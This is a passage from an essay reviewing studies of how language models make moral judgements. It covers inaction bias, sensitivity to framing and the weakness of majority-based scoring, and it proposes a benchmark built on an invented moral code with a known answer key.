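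The models' answers were also far more uniform than people's. In one set of 14 choices, 17.3 per cent of people's answers went against the majority, compared with at most 6.2 per cent for any model. When the researchers added the option of tossing a coin, people used it in most of the scenarios, but the models rarely did. Other wordings, such as "I need more information", made little difference for most models.

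Training changed how often models chose to toss a coin but did much less to teach them when to do so. Dickerson and colleagues trained four smaller models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people. When the coin was an option, one of them, Qwen-3-14B, went from predicting 45 per cent of people's decisions to predicting 66 per cent. But over 60 per cent of the trained models' coin tosses came in cases where the person had made a choice, and the models missed more than three quarters of the cases where the person had tossed a coin.

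This bears only indirectly on the ability to recognise silence. Someone may toss a coin because she can't find a rule, or because she thinks two patients have equal claims and either choice is permissible. In the second case, she has reached a verdict. The study records that she hesitated but not why, so we would have to ask her.

In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) collected questions that divide people, such as whether a patient should undergo a procedure that will leave him paraplegic but save four others from the same condition. Five models gave fairly neutral answers when the researchers asked them directly and offered neutrality as an option. When the same models had to judge between written arguments for each side, they were much more likely to favour one, although they could have declared a tie. In a preliminary trial without a neutral option, GPT-4o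 often picked a side. So a hospital can't assume that a model that is cautious in conversation will be equally cautious when a doctor asks it to compare two treatment plans.

Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, took 1,618 dilemmas from an online forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and compared the proportion of commenters who found each act acceptable with the proportion of a model's answers that did. The proportions were close where nearly everyone agreed. Where commenters split about evenly, they differed by an average of 0.34 for the GPT models. For example, if half the commenters accepted an act, the model might accept it 84 times out of 100. In such cases, even the best models frequently settled on one answer, usually "acceptable".

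### The same case in different words

To draw out M's consequences, a model must at least give the same verdict when a case is reworded, just as it must judge the two programmes against a disease consistently. We can test for this without knowing which verdicts are correct.

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared several models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. In dilemmas that set a moral rule against costs and benefits, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. A second study with 490 participants found the same bias. In that study, unlike people, every model except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no", so rephrasing a question could change a model's decision about the same physical action.

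Suppose a model with this second bias advises our doctor. If she asks whether she may move the occupied ventilator, it answers no. If she asks whether she must leave it where it is, it also answers no. But if she may not move it, she must leave it, so at least one answer is wrong about M. If M gives no verdict, both are wrong. The preference for inaction is harder to notice, because the model might answer "leave it" every time, and that sounds like a considered verdict.

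Smaller changes can matter as well. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' answers. They concluded that some earlier findings about models' moral judgements do not stand, because the way researchers presented the options had influenced the results.

Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, came closer to testing a moral fiction, because they asked models to answer from within a stated ethical theory: utilitarianism, deontology (which judges acts by rules) or virtue ethics (which judges them by the agent's character). Each scenario came in three versions. The researchers translated the answers into logical formulas, with help from another AI system and human annotators, and checked each pair of answers for contradictions.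 The rate of contradiction ranged from almost zero to 78 per cent, depending on the theory and the scenario.

The 78 per cent figure needs care because all three models were fairly small, and the versions of a scenario differed in the moral tension they emphasised as well as in style. A consistent utilitarian can answer two versions differently if one draws attention to a further consequence. The study also had no answer key, so it couldn't detect a model that misapplied utilitarianism in the same way each time.

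### Answers that people prefer

Other studies ask people to rate a model's moral advice. The best known is *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025). According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people compared GPT-4o's advice on 50 dilemmas with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the "Ethicist" column in *The New York Times*. They rated the model's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate, but their ratings for nuance did not differ significantly.

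The word "perceived" in the title matters because a rating for accuracy records how accurate an answer seemed to the rater, and an answer's style can sway readers. In an earlier experiment, Aharoni and colleagues had people evaluate ten pairs of answers to moral questions. Each pair had one answer from a university student and one from ChatGPT. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes ChatGPT's apparent advantage to its style.

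*Discerning What Matters* (2025) raises a related problem about models that predict moral opinions. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to mathematical questions would reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller, so its predictions would not make it competent at mathematics. This problem is less serious for a moral fiction, because a community's overt acceptance of a verdict can make it true in M, while people's opinions have no effect on the result of a division. Predicting what members would accept is therefore closer to knowing M than predicting their sums is to knowing arithmetic, though a perfect predictor would still copy the members' mistakes.

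Whether raters' preference is evidence of accuracy thus depends on the case. If M settles a case by a short inference, most raters can follow it, so their preference for an answer is some evidence that it is correct. If M is silent, no verdict is accurate, however many people like it. High ratings might then show that a system is good at drafting rules people would adopt, which is part of extending a fiction. But Dillion and colleagues' raters were judging advice to strangers. They had not adopted a common code and were not asked to live by the answers they preferred.

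### How majority scoring rewards a guess

Many tests give a model a point when it agrees with most people. This is often reasonable on a settled case, since most people will have applied the rules correctly. But a silent case usually has a majority answer too. If 60 members say that the doctor should leave the ventilator and 40 say that she should move it, the answer key will contain "leave it". A model that correctly reports that M has no verdict will get nothing, while a model that picks at random will get half a point on average, so the test rewards guessing over reporting silence.

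This can rank systems in the wrong order. The system from the 100-case example gave correct verdicts on 69 of the 70 settled cases and recognised 24 of the 30 silent ones. Suppose the majority is right on every settled case and half of the system's six verdicts on silent cases match the majority. A rival system gets only 66 settled cases right but confidently gives the majority's verdict on all 30 silent ones.

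| Scored against | First system | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| The majority's verdicts | 72 | 96 |
| What is true in M | 93 | 66 |

Dickerson and colleagues also conclude that agreement with the majority is not enough. They want a system to represent the range of people's views and to show uncertainty where people are uncertain. Matching that range would keep disagreement visible, but it wouldn't make the model report that M is silent. If 60 per cent of a community said "leave it" and 40 per cent said "move it", a model that gave those answers at the same rates would match the community perfectly. But every time the doctor asked, she would still receive a verdict that M doesn't contain, and on some nights the verdict would be different.

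Disagreement is also an unreliable sign that a moral fiction gives no verdict. People may disagree about a case that the fiction settles, because the inference is long or some of them have misread the facts. And strangers on a forum may all agree about a case that none of their moral codes covers, because they share a habit.

Before scoring, some studies remove or replace responses that give no verdict. Russo and colleagues' dataset leaves out comments saying that there wasn't enough information to judge. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, when a model declined to answer a dilemma, the researchers prompted it again to choose one of the options. That makes sense if the aim is to compare choices, but it turns refusals into verdicts. Training can have the same flaw. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program that learned from a medical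 ethicist's judgements. The program needed a definite answer to every training case, so the ethicist couldn't teach it that a case had no definite answer.

One alternative is to grade the reasoning instead of the verdict. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the benchmark MoReBench, which compares a model's visible reasoning with 23,018 criteria that experts wrote for 1,000 dilemmas. A criterion could reward a model for noticing that two duties have no ranking. But experts writing criteria for real dilemmas have to rely on their own view of what matters, whereas someone who wrote the fiction would know what it contains.

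### A test with a known answer key

A better test would use a fiction written for the purpose. The testers would state its principles and its rule for implicit truths, for example that the facts come from the case description and that no moral claim holds unless it follows from the principles. For each settled case, they would write out the derivation of the verdict. For each silent case, they would write two ways of completing the fiction that lead to opposite verdicts. Independent readers would then check for mistakes, as Ahuja and colleagues' annotators did. Only about 70 per cent of their edited stories passed that check, so the testers should expect to discard some cases.

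They would then change the principles and see whether the verdicts changed to match. Suppose, as before, that the duties in M can outweigh each other. In one case, a ventilator becomes free while two patients are waiting, one who has waited longer and one with better prospects. The other is the familiar case in which the ventilator is already in use by the patient who arrived first.

| Fiction | Free ventilator | Occupied ventilator |
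|---|---|---|
| M | Better prospects | Silent |
| M, but scarce treatment goes to whoever arrived first | Longer wait | Leave it |
| M, plus "stopping a ventilator is not killing" | Better prospects | Move it |
| M, plus "stopping a ventilator is killing" | Better prospects | Silent |
| M, plus that clause and "the duty not to kill comes first" | Better prospects | Leave it |

The second row closes the gap without mentioning killing. If withdrawal is killing, both principles favour the first patient, and if it isn't, the rule about arrival still does. The fourth row leaves the case open despite its seemingly decisive added clause, because the two duties still have no ranking. A model that always answers "leave it" gets two of the five occupied cases right, and so does one that always answers that the fiction is silent. A model that picks at random among the three answers has a 1 in 243 chance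 of getting all five right. The free ventilator is a weaker test in this small set because "better prospects" is right four times out of five, so a full version would need more fictions that reverse that answer.

Changing the fiction's principles in this way, while leaving the model unchanged, tests tracking directly. *CounterMoral* (2026) instead provides over 1,200 templates for editing a model's own moral judgements, such as its judgement about confessing to a mistake.

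The earlier studies suggest several precautions. Each case should appear in several wordings, including pairs such as "may she move it?" and "must she leave it?", and with the options in different orders and under different labels. The options should include both "the fiction is silent" and "more facts are needed", and some cases should omit a prognosis so that the second is correct. If every correct answer earns one point, a model maximizes its expected score by reporting silence whenever it assigns silence a higher probability than any particular verdict. Some fictions should be long, since errors may appear only after many steps.

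Testers would need to treat repugnant principles separately. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) found that models play villains less faithfully than kind characters, and attributes this to a conflict with their safety training. If a fiction made cruelty to strangers a duty, a model might be able to work out what followed and still give the wrong verdict, because its training discourages it from endorsing cruelty. Testers could compare these results with the model's results on a harmless invented rule, such as that it is wrong to wear green indoors. People should take the same test, partly because they too resist some moral claims in stories, and partly because a claim that a model is better than doctors requires scores for doctors.

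A high score would show that a system can work out what a stated code implies and notice where the code stops, but not that the system can extend a code well, because the answer key contains no extensions. The test also wouldn't provide an answer key for the hospital's own fiction. To check the system's verdicts there, the members would first have to write down which principles they accept and how to draw conclusions from them, and they might find that they disagree about that too.
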